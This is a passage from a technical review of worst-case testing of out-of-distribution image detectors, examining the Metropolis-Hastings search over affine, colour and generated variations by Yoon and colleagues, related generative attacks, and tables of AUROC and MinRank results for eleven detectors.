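The affine model has one parameter fewer than the full affine family because a single factor scales both directions. Yoon and colleagues set the parameter ranges by hand, and the ranges are wide for images 32 pixels across. Engstrom's group shifted CIFAR-10 images by at most 3 pixels in each direction, whereas these ranges allow a shift of 10 pixels right and 10 down, which pushes 53% of the picture out of the frame. The visible part of a house number is still not an animal or a vehicle, so the ranges are defensible for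 an outlier attack. They would be much harder to defend for an inlier attack, which could push most of a bird out of view.

### Altering one image or generating any image

Each outlier has its own affine and colour variation models, and every image in them keeps that outlier's content. Yoon and colleagues call these models instance-conditional. The StyleGAN2 model is unconditional, with a single set of images for all house numbers, none of which has to resemble a particular photograph.

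The instance-conditional and unconditional models suit different attackers. The illegal streamer mentioned earlier has to keep the boxing match on the screen, so they can use only the instance-conditional model. An attacker who needs just one house number, no matter which, to pass the detector can use the unconditional model.

The AUROC also means something different in each case. For the affine model, Yoon and colleagues run one search for each of 5,000 outliers and compare the most deceptive version of each with the inliers. For StyleGAN2, they run 5,000 searches over the same set. If every one of these searches were perfect, they would end at the same lowest score, and the AUROC would be the share of inliers that score below it. Any gap between that share and the reported AUROC shows how far the typical search fell short of the lowest score.

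### The adversarial distribution

The attacker wants the code with the lowest detector score f(g(z)). A search that only ever moves downhill can get stuck, as gradient search did with rotations. Yoon and colleagues instead draw codes at random from a distribution that favours low scores, which they call an adversarial distribution:

p(z) = exp(−f(g(z))/T) / C

The constant C is the integral of the numerator over all allowed codes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is finite because the scores and the code set are both bounded. The temperature T is a positive number that controls how strongly p is concentrated on codes with low scores.

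One way to arrive at this formula is to ask for codes that have a low average score but are also spread out, so that they cover different kinds of failure. Entropy, written H(p), measures the spread. The task is then to choose p to minimise

(average of f(g(z)) under p) − T · H(p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p(z) to zero gives f(g(z)) + T · log p(z) = constant, and solving for p(z) gives the formula above. Raising the temperature T shifts weight from deception to spread.

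The constant C cancels when two codes are compared:

p(z₁) / p(z₂) = exp((f(g(z₂)) − f(g(z₁))) / T)

If z₁ scores 3 units lower than z₂, it is exp(3) ≈ 20 times as probable at T = 1 and exp(6) ≈ 403 times as probable at T = 0.5. Yoon and colleagues standardise each detector's scores so that inliers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A unit is therefore one standard deviation of the inlier scores, and T = 1 means roughly the same thing for detectors whose raw scores have very different scales.

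As T approaches 0, sampling from p becomes the same as finding the worst case. Let m be the lowest score in the variation model and δ any small margin. Codes that score above m + δ then have a total probability of at most

(V / v) · exp(−δ / (2T))

where V is the volume of the whole code set and v is the volume of the codes that score below m + δ/2. If the score varies continuously with the code, v is greater than zero. The exponential then shrinks to nothing as T falls, whatever the ratio V/v, and all the probability collects at the lowest scores.

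At T = 1 the ratio still matters. Suppose one thousandth of the codes score 3 units lower than the others. At T = 1 they have only about 2% of the probability, because the other codes so outnumber them. Their share rises to 29% at T = 0.5 and 99% at T = 0.25.

### Sampling with Metropolis-Hastings

Computing C would require the score of every code. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method from 1953, avoids this because it only ever compares two codes. Yoon and colleagues apply it as follows:

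1. Draw a starting code at random from the allowed set and compute its detector score.
2. Propose a new code by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the current one.
3. Generate the new image and compute its score, which takes one query to the detector.
4. Move to the new code with probability min(1, exp((f(old) − f(new))/T)). Otherwise stay at the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chain has taken 2,000 steps, then keep the image with the lowest score along the way.

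The algorithm always accepts a lower score. At T = 1 it accepts a rise of 0.5 units with probability 0.61 and a rise of 3 units with probability 0.05. These uphill moves let the chain leave a local minimum.

The acceptance rule produces the right distribution, p, because under p the chain moves between any two codes equally often in each direction. Suppose a scores lower than b. Moves from a to b occur at a rate proportional to exp(−f(a)/T) · exp((f(a) − f(b))/T), which simplifies to exp(−f(b)/T). Moves from b to a are always accepted, so their rate is also proportional to exp(−f(b)/T). Once the chain's distribution reaches p, it therefore stays there.

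Two details in the paper's appendix could mislead anyone reimplementing the method. The appendix gives the acceptance probability as min{1, exp((E(new) − E(old))/T)}. If E is the detector score, as in the main text, this has the wrong sign and would drive the chain towards images that the detector flags most confidently. It is probably a misprint, because the reported searches do lower the scores. The appendix also takes the chain's final code, whereas the main text takes the code with the lowest score. Only the main text's version is a worst-case search. At T = 1, the final code is a typical draw from p.

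### What 2,000 steps at T = 1 can establish

Yoon and colleagues point out that the chain will visit every minimum of the score if it runs for long enough. More precisely, it will eventually come arbitrarily close to each minimum, but the guarantee is asymptotic and does not limit how many steps this takes. Random search, which draws codes uniformly, has the same guarantee if it runs forever, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Metropolis-Hastings. The case for Metropolis-Hastings has to rest on how well it searches in a limited number of steps.

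Yoon and colleagues compare Metropolis-Hastings with coordinate descent, which adjusts one parameter at a time. In their example with affine versions of a house number, coordinate descent got stuck while Metropolis-Hastings reached the lowest score, and they report the same pattern for many detectors. Random search with the same number of queries would have been a harder test, since it did well against gradient search in experiments by Engstrom's group.

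The variation model determines how much of the search space 2,000 queries can cover. A grid of 2,000 queries would allow fewer than five values for each of the five affine parameters. If each parameter range is rescaled to length 1, a typical Metropolis-Hastings step rotates the image by about 9 degrees and shifts it by 2 pixels along each axis. These steps cross the whole range quickly but are too coarse to settle precisely into a narrow minimum. For StyleGAN2, where each code has 64 numbers, 2,000 steps can examine only a tiny part of the possible codes.

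The results for StyleGAN2 confirm that most chains stop well short of the minimum. With generated house numbers as outliers, the certified detector GOOD had an AUROC of 0.515 after the search. The most deceptive image from 1,000 chains scored higher than only about 16% of the inliers, so the AUROC would have been about 0.16 if every chain had found an image that deceptive.

Lowering the temperature would not necessarily fix this. Suppose the only way from one group of deceptive images to a worse one is a step that raises the score by 8 units. At T = 1, the chain accepts such a step about once in 3,000 proposals, so it has roughly an even chance of crossing in 2,000 steps, even if it proposes the step every time. At T = 0.5, it accepts the step about once in 9 million proposals. Simulated annealing, the method that inspired Yoon and colleagues, addresses this by starting at a high temperature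 and cooling slowly. They instead keep T at 1 throughout. This is less of a problem because they keep the best image from the whole path, so the chain only has to pass through a deceptive region once. Running several chains for each outlier would help more, since the affine search gives each image a single starting point.

More thorough searches take longer. One run of 5,000 chains with 2,000 steps each requires 10 million queries. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, these queries take about 30 minutes for GOOD and 74 hours for CSI, the slowest detector they tested. These times exclude generating the images.

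A low AUROC from this search is still strong evidence that the detector is weak, even if the search did not converge, but a high AUROC is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust.

### Generative attacks on classifiers

Researchers used generative models to attack classifiers before anyone tried this on OOD detectors. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that the classifier labels differently from people. The image need not be close to an existing one. The paper gives the example of an attacker who makes a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an old one.

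They train a GAN that takes a class y as well as a code z, then use gradients to search for a code that minimises

−log f(y′ | x) − λ₂ · log c(y | x) + λ₁ · (penalty for moving z away from its random start)

where x is the generated image. The first term (in which f is the classifier's probability, not a detector score) rewards the wrong label y′. In the second term, c is another classifier, which has to go on recognising the intended class. The penalty keeps different searches from all ending at the same image.

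Song and colleagues tested this on two classifiers of handwritten digits with certified robustness. The stronger certificate guaranteed that pixel changes within a radius of 0.1 could fool the classifier on at most 5.8% of images. The search produced images that the classifier got wrong, and people labeled 88.8% of them as the intended digit. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the certificate, which covers only pixel changes within that radius.

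An attack on a detector is simpler in that the search needs no second classifier, because the generated image only has to remain an outlier and does not have to belong to a particular class.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) adjust attributes of a face photograph, such as age or the presence of glasses, until a gender classifier fails. Their generator G(x, a) takes the photograph x and a list of attributes a, so it is essentially an instance-conditional variation model. Attacks were more effective with more adjustable attributes.

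Both methods allow the attacker to use realistic images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy, but that other adversarial examples lie on it. Robustness to those on the manifold was closely related to ordinary generalisation, and training on them improved generalisation. By analogy, a realistic house number that deceives a detector exposes a failure on the kind of image that ordinary testing is supposed to sample, and such an image could turn up without an attacker.

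A tester may also want to cover changes that have no simple formula, such as different lighting. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns the set of allowed changes from examples of perturbed images. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns an image and a code into an altered version of that image. The paper also proposes measures of how well the learned set fits real perturbed data. Affine transformations don't require a learned set, because their parameters define the set exactly.

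Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, come closest to the adversarial distribution. They sample images from a product of two parts:

p(x) proportional to exp(−c · loss(x)) · q(x)

The loss is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and q is high for images that resemble the original. If q is a Gaussian centred on the original, the result is an ordinary l2 attack. Zhang and colleagues also train q on rotated, shifted and distorted copies of a digit, so that the attack can make those changes freely. Yoon's group uses a distribution of the same form, but over codes instead of pixels, with equal weight on every allowed code in place of q and the detector score as the loss. The constant c corresponds to 1/T.

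Their experiments on ImageNet photographs show that a lower temperature can make altered images easier to spot when realism is only a soft preference. Raising c from 5 to 20 increased the success rate against a ResNet50 from 84.5% to 91.3%. People who saw each original beside its altered version mistook the original for the altered one 31.2% of the time at c = 5 and 25.4% at c = 20, where guessing would give 50%.

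### Diffusion models and text-guided edits

Later attacks mostly replace GANs with diffusion models. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attributes the switch to the better images diffusion models produce. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears, and an attack can nudge each step towards an image the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, AdvDiff, and a series of later variants.

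*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) presents ScoreAG, which can synthesise a new image or transform an existing one. Both versions push the image towards the wrong label at each step, and the second also pulls it towards the original photograph. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier kept 71.8% accuracy under a strong l-infinity attack but only 38.9% when ScoreAG transformed the images.

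An attack can change an image's content even when it stays close to the original code. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, give an example in which an earlier diffusion attack removed a woman from a photograph of her in a sled with a man beside her. They argue that even small changes to a code can alter the image considerably. Pixel norms have the opposite problem, because a large change can leave the content intact. SCA therefore recovers a more faithful set of noise patterns for the original photograph and uses a written description of it to guide the attack.

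In 2026, Song, Go and Jung replaced the numerical code with written instructions in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. A language model proposes changes to a photograph's background, weather and surface materials, and an image editor makes them. The search keeps combinations that bring the classifier closer to an error. It needs only the classifier's output scores and uses at most 100 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against a ResNet-50, and successful attacks took 9.1 queries on average.

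All of these attacks target classifiers. The last needs no gradients, so it could be adapted to attack a detector with little change, by keeping the edits that lower f(x). The diffusion attacks that rely on guidance would usually need white-box access to the detector. Either approach would give a more varied test than a StyleGAN2 trained on 32-pixel images, but would also make it harder to know what the generated images show.

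### Whether generated images are still valid outliers

A tester can be fairly sure what an image shows after an affine transformation, but a generator can make mistakes, and a search for the lowest score may pick out those mistakes. Yoon and colleagues found that their StyleGAN2 search sometimes returned images that look like noise, which did not happen when they sampled from the generator normally.

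Rare failures are enough to explain the difference. Suppose one code in 100,000 produces noise. Someone who inspects 5,000 random samples has about a 5% chance of seeing any noise. A search that evaluates 10 million codes would find about 100 such codes by chance, and it will tend to move towards them if the detector gives noise a low score.

Yoon and colleagues kept these images, reasoning that noise is clearly not an animal or a vehicle, which is consistent with their definition of an outlier. But a detector that accepts noise may still reject a realistic house number, so these results do not support the claim that the search tests natural variation. Reporting the noise images separately would have made the results easier to interpret.

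A more serious error occurs if the generator produces an actual inlier. This is unlikely when the outliers are house numbers and the inliers are CIFAR-10 images. But if the generator produces wolves and one of the inlier classes is dogs, the search for the wolf that the detector rates most dog-like may end at a picture that anyone would call a dog. The test would then record a failure even though the detector was right to accept the picture.

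Such errors can bias the AUROC considerably. If 30% of the images a search returns are really inliers, and those images alone have an AUROC of 0.20, then an overall AUROC of 0.50 means the valid outliers have an AUROC of 0.63.

Limiting the search to typical codes does not solve the problem. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) searches for codes that are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones but produce images outside the generator's expected range, and it reports such codes for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. Checking the images with a second classifier is not sufficient either. *AT-GAN* (2019) criticises the GAN attack from 2018 because a classifier may assign the intended class to an image that does not look realistic to people.

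Human judgement is therefore the standard check. In the 2018 study, five people labelled each image and could also answer that it was not legitimate or fitted no class. They agreed with the intended label for most digits, but in attacks on the stronger certified classifier, the agreement rate for images meant to show a 1 was only 57.3%.

Kollovieh and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what the search itself does to validity. They asked 60 people to label CIFAR-10-style images and took the majority answer:

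| Images | Labelled as intended by people | Labelled as intended by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 98% |
| Synthesised without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Real, then transformed by the attack | 94% | 2% |
| Synthesised by the attack | 70% | 0% |

Each row covers only 50 images, but the drop from 94% to 70% for synthesised images is large. The generator was the same, so the attack must have favoured images that were ambiguous or wrong. The figure for transformed images was 94%, but those images were on average only 0.68 from the originals in l2 distance, far less than a one-pixel shift can produce. This result therefore gives little support to transformations that change an image much more.

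Some recent attacks rely on automatic checks instead. Pan and colleagues use neural networks to measure similarity to the original. In the text-guided attack of Song, Go and Jung, the language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the main object has survived. This takes little enough computation to run on every image, but the model may share blind spots with the system it checks. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) compares each adversarial image with a non-adversarial exemplar, which helps separate the effect of the attack from the generator's usual flaws.

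*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses a better question for people. Seven participants each viewed 100 generated images and said whether each picture contained the intended object, the object the model had predicted, both or neither. The "both" option identifies pictures in which the model's answer is also correct. A test of a detector could use a simpler question, whether the picture shows any of the inlier classes, which for CIFAR-10 are ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

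A generator trained on house numbers may also never produce a rare typeface or an unusual colour, and no search can find a failure outside the generator's range. The real test set sometimes contains worse cases than the search finds. For SNGP, a detector based on an uncertainty estimate, only 8 of 10,000 inliers scored below the most deceptive real celebrity face, compared with about 13 for the most deceptive generated one. The difference is small and could also be due to an incomplete search, but it is a good reason to test real outliers as well as generated ones. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector catches every possible outlier, though they expect better generators to improve coverage.

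### Generating outliers for testing and for training

Many papers on OOD detection generate outliers to train a detector, not to test one. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) describes Dream-OOD, which picks points at the edges of the inlier classes in a space shared by images and text, then uses a diffusion model to turn them into training images. In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) do something similar for individual objects in a scene. They note that earlier methods that generate only features, not images, can work well but don't let researchers see what the detector learned from.

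*GOOD* (2025), which is unrelated to the certified detector of the same name, uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards images that are unlikely under the inlier distribution. The paper lists the diffusion model's limited diversity as a weakness.

Testing a fixed detector and training one require different outliers. A test needs the single most deceptive valid outlier, and an invalid one makes the detector look worse than it is. Training data needs a broad range of outliers near the boundary with the inliers, and an invalid one trains the detector to reject real inliers, as happened with the certified detector GOOD. A researcher who uses one generator for both also risks measuring only how well the detector has learned that generator's style.

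A tester can use a fixed set of synthetic outliers instead of searching for adversarial ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a large image collection for research on OOD detection, adds 25 types of synthetic outlier to its tests, with 500 images of each. The types include random coloured shapes and inlier photographs with shuffled colour channels. A fixed set is easy to reproduce and gives every detector the same test, but it measures average performance, not the worst case. A photograph of an almond with its red and blue channels swapped still shows an almond, so a detector of new classes should accept it, but this benchmark counts it as an outlier.

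## How detectors fare in the worst case

Yoon and colleagues tested 14 detectors by searching over affine transformations. The search lowered AUROC for every detector on house numbers and for all but one on celebrity faces. The transformations also leave part of the frame empty, so it is less clear how much of the loss comes from the change in geometry.

### The detectors and the attacks

The experiment used the CIFAR-10 inliers, the two outlier sets and the 2,000-step search described earlier, with rotations of up to 45 degrees and shifts of up to 10 pixels along each axis. The paper's main text mentions shear along both axes, which would make six parameters, but its appendix lists five, with a single shear.

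For comparison, Yoon and colleagues ran an l-infinity attack with a radius of 0.01, which was also black-box. At each step, the attack picked a pixel value at random, estimated from the detector's output which direction would lower the score, and moved the value that way. Over 20,000 steps, it adjusted each of the 3,072 values only six or seven times on average.

Eleven of the 14 detectors in the results table count as "strong", meaning they had an AUROC above 0.9 on unaltered house numbers, public PyTorch code and reproducible results. The text lists only ten strong detectors and 13 in total, so one was probably a late addition. Because the strong detectors were selected partly for high AUROCs on unaltered house numbers, their results on faces are a fairer measure of how they perform without an attack.

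Earlier sections introduced most of the strong detectors. This section uses the milder version of GOOD. CEDA lowers a classifier's confidence on training outliers, much as outlier exposure does. ROWL, from Sehwag's group, adds background classes for outliers and trains against pixel attacks. NAE is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and it scores the image by the error in the rebuilt version.

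### Results under affine transformations

The table lists the strong detectors in order of their AUROC on house numbers under affine attack. The last row gives the averages of the other rows.

| Detector | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, l-infinity | SVHN, affine | CelebA, no attack | CelebA, l-infinity | CelebA, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.463 | 0.892 |
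| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.867 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.336 |
| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.627 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.593 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.992 | 0.593 | 0.678 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.035 | 0.394 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.991 | 0.809 | 0.374 |
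| CEDA | 0.987 | 0.690 | 0.636 | 0.981 | 0.878 | 0.343 |
| SSD | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.631 | 0.780 | 0.231 | 0.564 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.939 | 0.852 | 0.580 |
| Average | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.919 | 0.601 | 0.568 |

Without an attack, the detectors' AUROCs on house numbers lie between 0.935 and 0.998. Under affine attack they range from 0.565 to 0.940, so detectors that score almost the same on the ordinary benchmark can differ much more under attack. For example, outlier exposure and ROWL both score 0.997 without an attack, but fall to 0.751 and 0.675 with one.

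No detector does worse than chance on transformed house numbers, but four do on transformed faces. CEDA's AUROC falls from 0.981 on unaltered faces to 0.343 on transformed ones. Given a random CIFAR-10 photograph and one of those transformed faces, CEDA would rate the face as more normal about two times in three.

CSI and ATOM come first and second on both outlier sets. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI does well because its training uses similar transformations. ATOM's figures are still high, but the share of inlier-outlier pairs that it ranks wrongly rises from 0.4% to 9.2% on house numbers and from 0.2% to 13.3% on faces.

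The order of the other detectors is less stable. SNGP is third on house numbers and last on faces. The rank correlation between the two affine columns is 0.50, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Two outlier sets are therefore too few to rank the detectors in the middle of the table.

### Whether training against pixel attacks helps

GOOD, ACET, ATOM and ROWL are all trained to be robust to small pixel changes. Each has a lower AUROC under the affine attack than under the l-infinity attack, on both outlier sets. The same is true of CEDA and NAE. The remaining five detectors have a lower AUROC under the l-infinity attack.

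Under the l-infinity attack on house numbers, ACET does much better than outlier exposure, with an AUROC of 0.905 compared with 0.566. Under affine attack, their AUROCs on house numbers are 0.753 and 0.751, a difference smaller than the sampling error of either figure (about 0.004 with this many images), and ACET does worse than outlier exposure on faces. Yoon and colleagues conclude that training for robustness against one threat model does not necessarily improve robustness against others.

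That conclusion is right as worded, but in another pair of detectors, CEDA and ACET, the one trained against pixel attacks was also more robust to affine transformations. Hein and colleagues proposed the two together, and the main difference between them is that only ACET searches for the worst image near each training outlier. (The paper by Yoon and colleagues lists CEDA among the adversarially trained detectors, which seems to be a mistake.) Both networks came from the same public repository and used the same collection of web photographs as training outliers. Under affine attack, ACET scored 0.753 to CEDA's 0.636 on one set and 0.593 to 0.343 on the other.

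Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because each detector is represented by a single network and the networks differ in more than one respect. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 out-of-distribution detectors on 56 networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. A detector's performance depended strongly on the training method, and no detector was best on every network. A difference in training could easily explain a gap of 0.1 between two downloaded networks.

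ATOM shows that one detector can resist both kinds of attack reasonably well. Like ATOM, ROWL gives outliers classes of their own and trains against pixel attacks, yet it falls to 0.675 and 0.374. ATOM also selects training outliers close to the boundary with the inliers, which may explain its advantage. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the selection step and repeating the affine attack.

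Across all eleven detectors, robustness to the l-infinity attack is a poor predictor of robustness to the affine attack. The rank correlation between the two is 0.17 on house numbers and 0.29 on faces, and with so few detectors, values this small are consistent with no relation.

The l-infinity column also overstates the robustness of some detectors. Yoon and colleagues note that their black-box attack should be weaker than the white-box attack Bitterwolf and colleagues ran at the same radius. The white-box attack reduced outlier exposure's score on house numbers to 0.037, compared with 0.566 here, though on a different network. The averages in the table therefore don't show that affine attacks are about as damaging as pixel attacks in general. A white-box pixel attack would probably do more damage than the affine search to most detectors without adversarial training.

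ACET's result does not depend on this weakness, since its AUROC was 0.880 under the white-box attack, well above its 0.753 under the affine attack.

### Changes of colour and generated images

The same search also covered changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and images from StyleGAN2, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | SVHN, colour | SVHN, generated | CelebA, colour | CelebA, generated |
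|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.484 |
| ATOM | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.976 | 0.771 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.145 |
| NAE | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.343 | 0.098 |
| ACET | 0.868 | 0.425 | 0.904 | 0.631 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.916 | 0.736 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| ROWL | 0.969 | 0.659 | 0.933 | 0.559 |
| CEDA | 0.912 | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.636 |
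| SSD | 0.936 | 0.479 | 0.674 | 0.288 |
| GOOD | 0.664 | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.570 |
| Average | 0.850 | 0.482 | 0.714 | 0.451 |

Most detectors withstand colour changes better than affine ones. CEDA, for instance, has an AUROC of 0.908 on recoloured faces and 0.343 on affinely transformed ones. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector are the exceptions on both outlier sets. The Mahalanobis detector classifies pink or cyan images as inliers with high confidence, and the colour search can turn almost any face pink or cyan.

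These comparisons depend on the range of changes each search could try. The colour search could shift the hue all the way round the colour wheel but could only halve the contrast, and there is no common scale for comparing these changes with a rotation of 45 degrees. The two columns do show that detectors differ in which changes they withstand. ROWL is among the most robust to colour changes and among the least robust to affine changes of faces, so testing only one would give a misleading picture of its robustness.

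The search over generated images gives the lowest average on both sets. CSI remains good on house numbers, at 0.893, but does slightly worse than guessing on faces. Some of these losses may come from images in which the generator failed and produced noise, as the previous section explained. That makes them harder to interpret than the losses under affine attack, because affine transformations cannot turn a house number into noise.

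### The most deceptive image

An AUROC averages over thousands of outliers, but an attacker who can generate any house number needs only one that fools the detector. Yoon and colleagues therefore also report MinRank, the number of inliers, out of 10,000, that score below the most deceptive outlier. A perfect detector has a MinRank of 10,000. If a detector has a MinRank of 6,000, its operator would have to reject 4,000 inliers to reject every outlier in the test.

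The figures for generated images come from 1,000 chains and are averages over five runs:

| Detector | SVHN, real | SVHN, generated | CelebA, real | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 8,208 | 6,866 | 3,727 | 3,225 |
| ATOM | 6,203 | 1,522 | 7,517 | 1,240 |
| SNGP | 2,427 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| NAE | 11 | 0 | 616 | 39 |
| ACET | 3,414 | 1,304 | 4,845 | 2,917 |
| Outlier exposure | 5,636 | 1,774 | 5,217 | 1,947 |
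| Mahalanobis | 69 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| ROWL | 5,213 | 260 | 2,454 | 644 |
| CEDA | 3,348 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| SSD | 4,133 | 691 | 2,335 | 1,211 |
| GOOD | 2,141 | 1,609 | 3,558 | 1,720 |

Detectors do much worse on MinRank than on AUROC, even before any attack. ATOM has an AUROC of 0.996 on real house numbers, but catching all of them would require rejecting 38% of inliers. For generated house numbers, the figure is 85%. The Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.993 on real house numbers, yet it scores one of them as more normal than over 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

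The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On generated house numbers, CEDA has a slightly higher AUROC than ACET, 0.435 against 0.425. But the search found an image that CEDA rates as more normal than every inlier, while the most deceptive image for ACET still scores higher than 1,304 of them. ACET is the better choice against an attacker who needs only one success, unless CEDA's failure was an image of noise that the attacker could not use.

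Some of these values would probably fall with more searching. ROWL's 260 has a standard error of 179 over five runs, so the standard deviation between single runs was about 400. Yoon and colleagues do not report MinRank for affine transformations, where each outlier has its own set of images. A count of how many of the 5,000 transformed outliers rank below, say, half of the inliers would still be useful, because an attacker with many images to choose from would start with those.

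### Patterns of failure and transfer

Detectors with known weaknesses provide a check on the search before it is trusted on strong detectors. Glow, PixelCNN++ and a plain autoencoder are weak detectors in this experiment, and researchers already knew that all three tend to accept blurry or nearly uniform images. The search found such images. On faces, the affine search lowered Glow's AUROC from 0.542 to 0.008, PixelCNN++'s from 0.639 to 0.085 and the autoencoder's from 0.533 to 0.159. This shows that the search can find a large and easy weakness, but does little to test whether it can find a narrow one.

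The strong detectors fail in more varied ways. ACET tends to accept generated faces with a particular expression, and SSD repeatedly accepts photographs of blonde white women. Yoon and colleagues identified these patterns by looking at the most deceptive images and did not measure how often these failures occur. A systematic failure on one group of people would matter if someone used such a detector to screen photographs.

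Images found by attacking one detector sometimes fooled others. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector both failed on images found this way. Images that fooled one of GOOD, ACET, CEDA and outlier exposure, which are all classifiers that score by confidence, tended to fool the others in that group. The same was true of SSD and CSI, which both use self-supervised features. However, outlier exposure and CSI each detected the other's worst cases.

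Because deceptive images transfer within a family, an attacker who cannot query the target thousands of times could search for them on a similar detector and submit only the results. The lack of transfer between families suggests a defence: run two unlike detectors and reject any image that either flags. But an attacker who can query the combined system can search for images that deceive both detectors, and this experiment did not include such a search.

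### Black borders

As in the tests of classifiers, the results could depend on what fills the part of the frame that a transformation leaves empty. Yoon and colleagues name the function they used, from the image toolkit of the machine-learning library PyTorch, but do not give its fill or interpolation settings. According to the function's manual page, PyTorch's *affine*, it copies the nearest pixel by default when interpolating and has no preset fill colour. A later release of the code, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._geometry*, puts zeros in the empty area when the user gives no colour. Unless the researchers changed these defaults, the gaps were black and the transformed images had jagged edges instead of the blur that comes from averaging neighbouring pixels.

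A shift of 10 pixels along both axes turns 53% of the frame black if the image keeps its size, 59% if the search also shrinks it to 0.9 times its size, and 12% if the search enlarges it to 1.5 times its size. Even random shifts from the allowed range leave about 29% of the frame black on average.

Filling with zeros would not matter on some image sets. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), which attacks digit classifiers with the full family of affine transformations, also does this and notes that it suits MNIST, where the background is already black. Images of house numbers and faces have no such background, so a black border adds a new object to the picture.

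The border probably causes much of the drop for the weak detectors. They accept plain images, and the quickest way to make a photograph plainer with an affine transformation is to move half of it out of the frame. For the strong detectors, the border could make outliers easier or harder to detect, since a large black area looks unusual but might also hide the digits that identified the image as an outlier.

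Some evidence suggests that borders cause only part of the drop in detection performance. Colour changes leave no border but still lower the average AUROC on house numbers from 0.981 to 0.850. In experiments by Engstrom's group, classifiers also failed under rotation with reflected corners and on an enlarged canvas. However, those experiments tested classifiers rather than detectors, and their shifts were at most 3 pixels.

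To help determine whether the black border lowers the score, a tester could take the worst transformation for each outlier, note which pixels it turned black, and black out the same pixels in the unaltered image. If the score fell as far as it did under the transformation, the border, not the rotation or shear, would be responsible. The tester could also repeat the search with reflected borders instead of black ones.

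### Chance, search and range

The results table has no column for random transformations, so readers cannot separate the average effect of the transformations from the added effect of the search. For example, if inlier scores have a mean of 0, outlier scores have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.983. If each transformation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to an outlier's score, one random transformation lowers the AUROC only slightly, to 0.977. But the lowest of 2,000 independent draws is typically 1.7 below the unaltered score, and an attacker who always submits it lowers the AUROC to 0.82.

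Another detector might fall to 0.82 under a single random transformation and only slightly further under the full search. An operator who expects crooked photographs but no attacker could safely use the first detector and should avoid the second. The published figures don't distinguish the two cases. Adding a column for random transformations would have taken very little computing, since one transformation per outlier needs 5,000 queries and the full search needs 10 million.

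On faces, CSI's AUROC is slightly higher under affine attack (0.892) than without one (0.890). A perfect search on the same images could not raise the AUROC, because the allowed transformations include leaving the image unchanged. One explanation is that the images differ, since the clean figures are for the test split and the search used the first 5,000 images. A difference of 0.002 is within the sampling error. Glow and PixelCNN++ show a similar small rise under the l-infinity attack, which fits this explanation.

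The search may also have missed the unaltered face. Its steps are coarse and its starting point is random, so it may never come close to zero rotation, shift and shear all at once. If CSI rates transformed faces as more likely to be outliers than upright ones, the original image is the attacker's best choice. Adding it to the list of candidates would have taken one more query per outlier. Either way, 0.892 is weak evidence that CSI resists affine attacks on faces, though it suggests that the attacks gain little.

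Yoon and colleagues report results for only one hand-picked set of ranges. Narrower ranges could only make the true worst case milder, but the table doesn't show by how much. A detector that fails only when half the picture is missing is much more robust than one that fails after a rotation of 5 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe reported failure rates at a series of rotation limits for their runway system, and a similar curve would be more informative here than a single number.

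The low figures are still meaningful despite these reservations, which mostly concern why detectors fail and how they compare with one another. GOOD accepted many images that are plainly neither animals nor vehicles, and that was an error whatever the border looked like.

### A later test on defect detection

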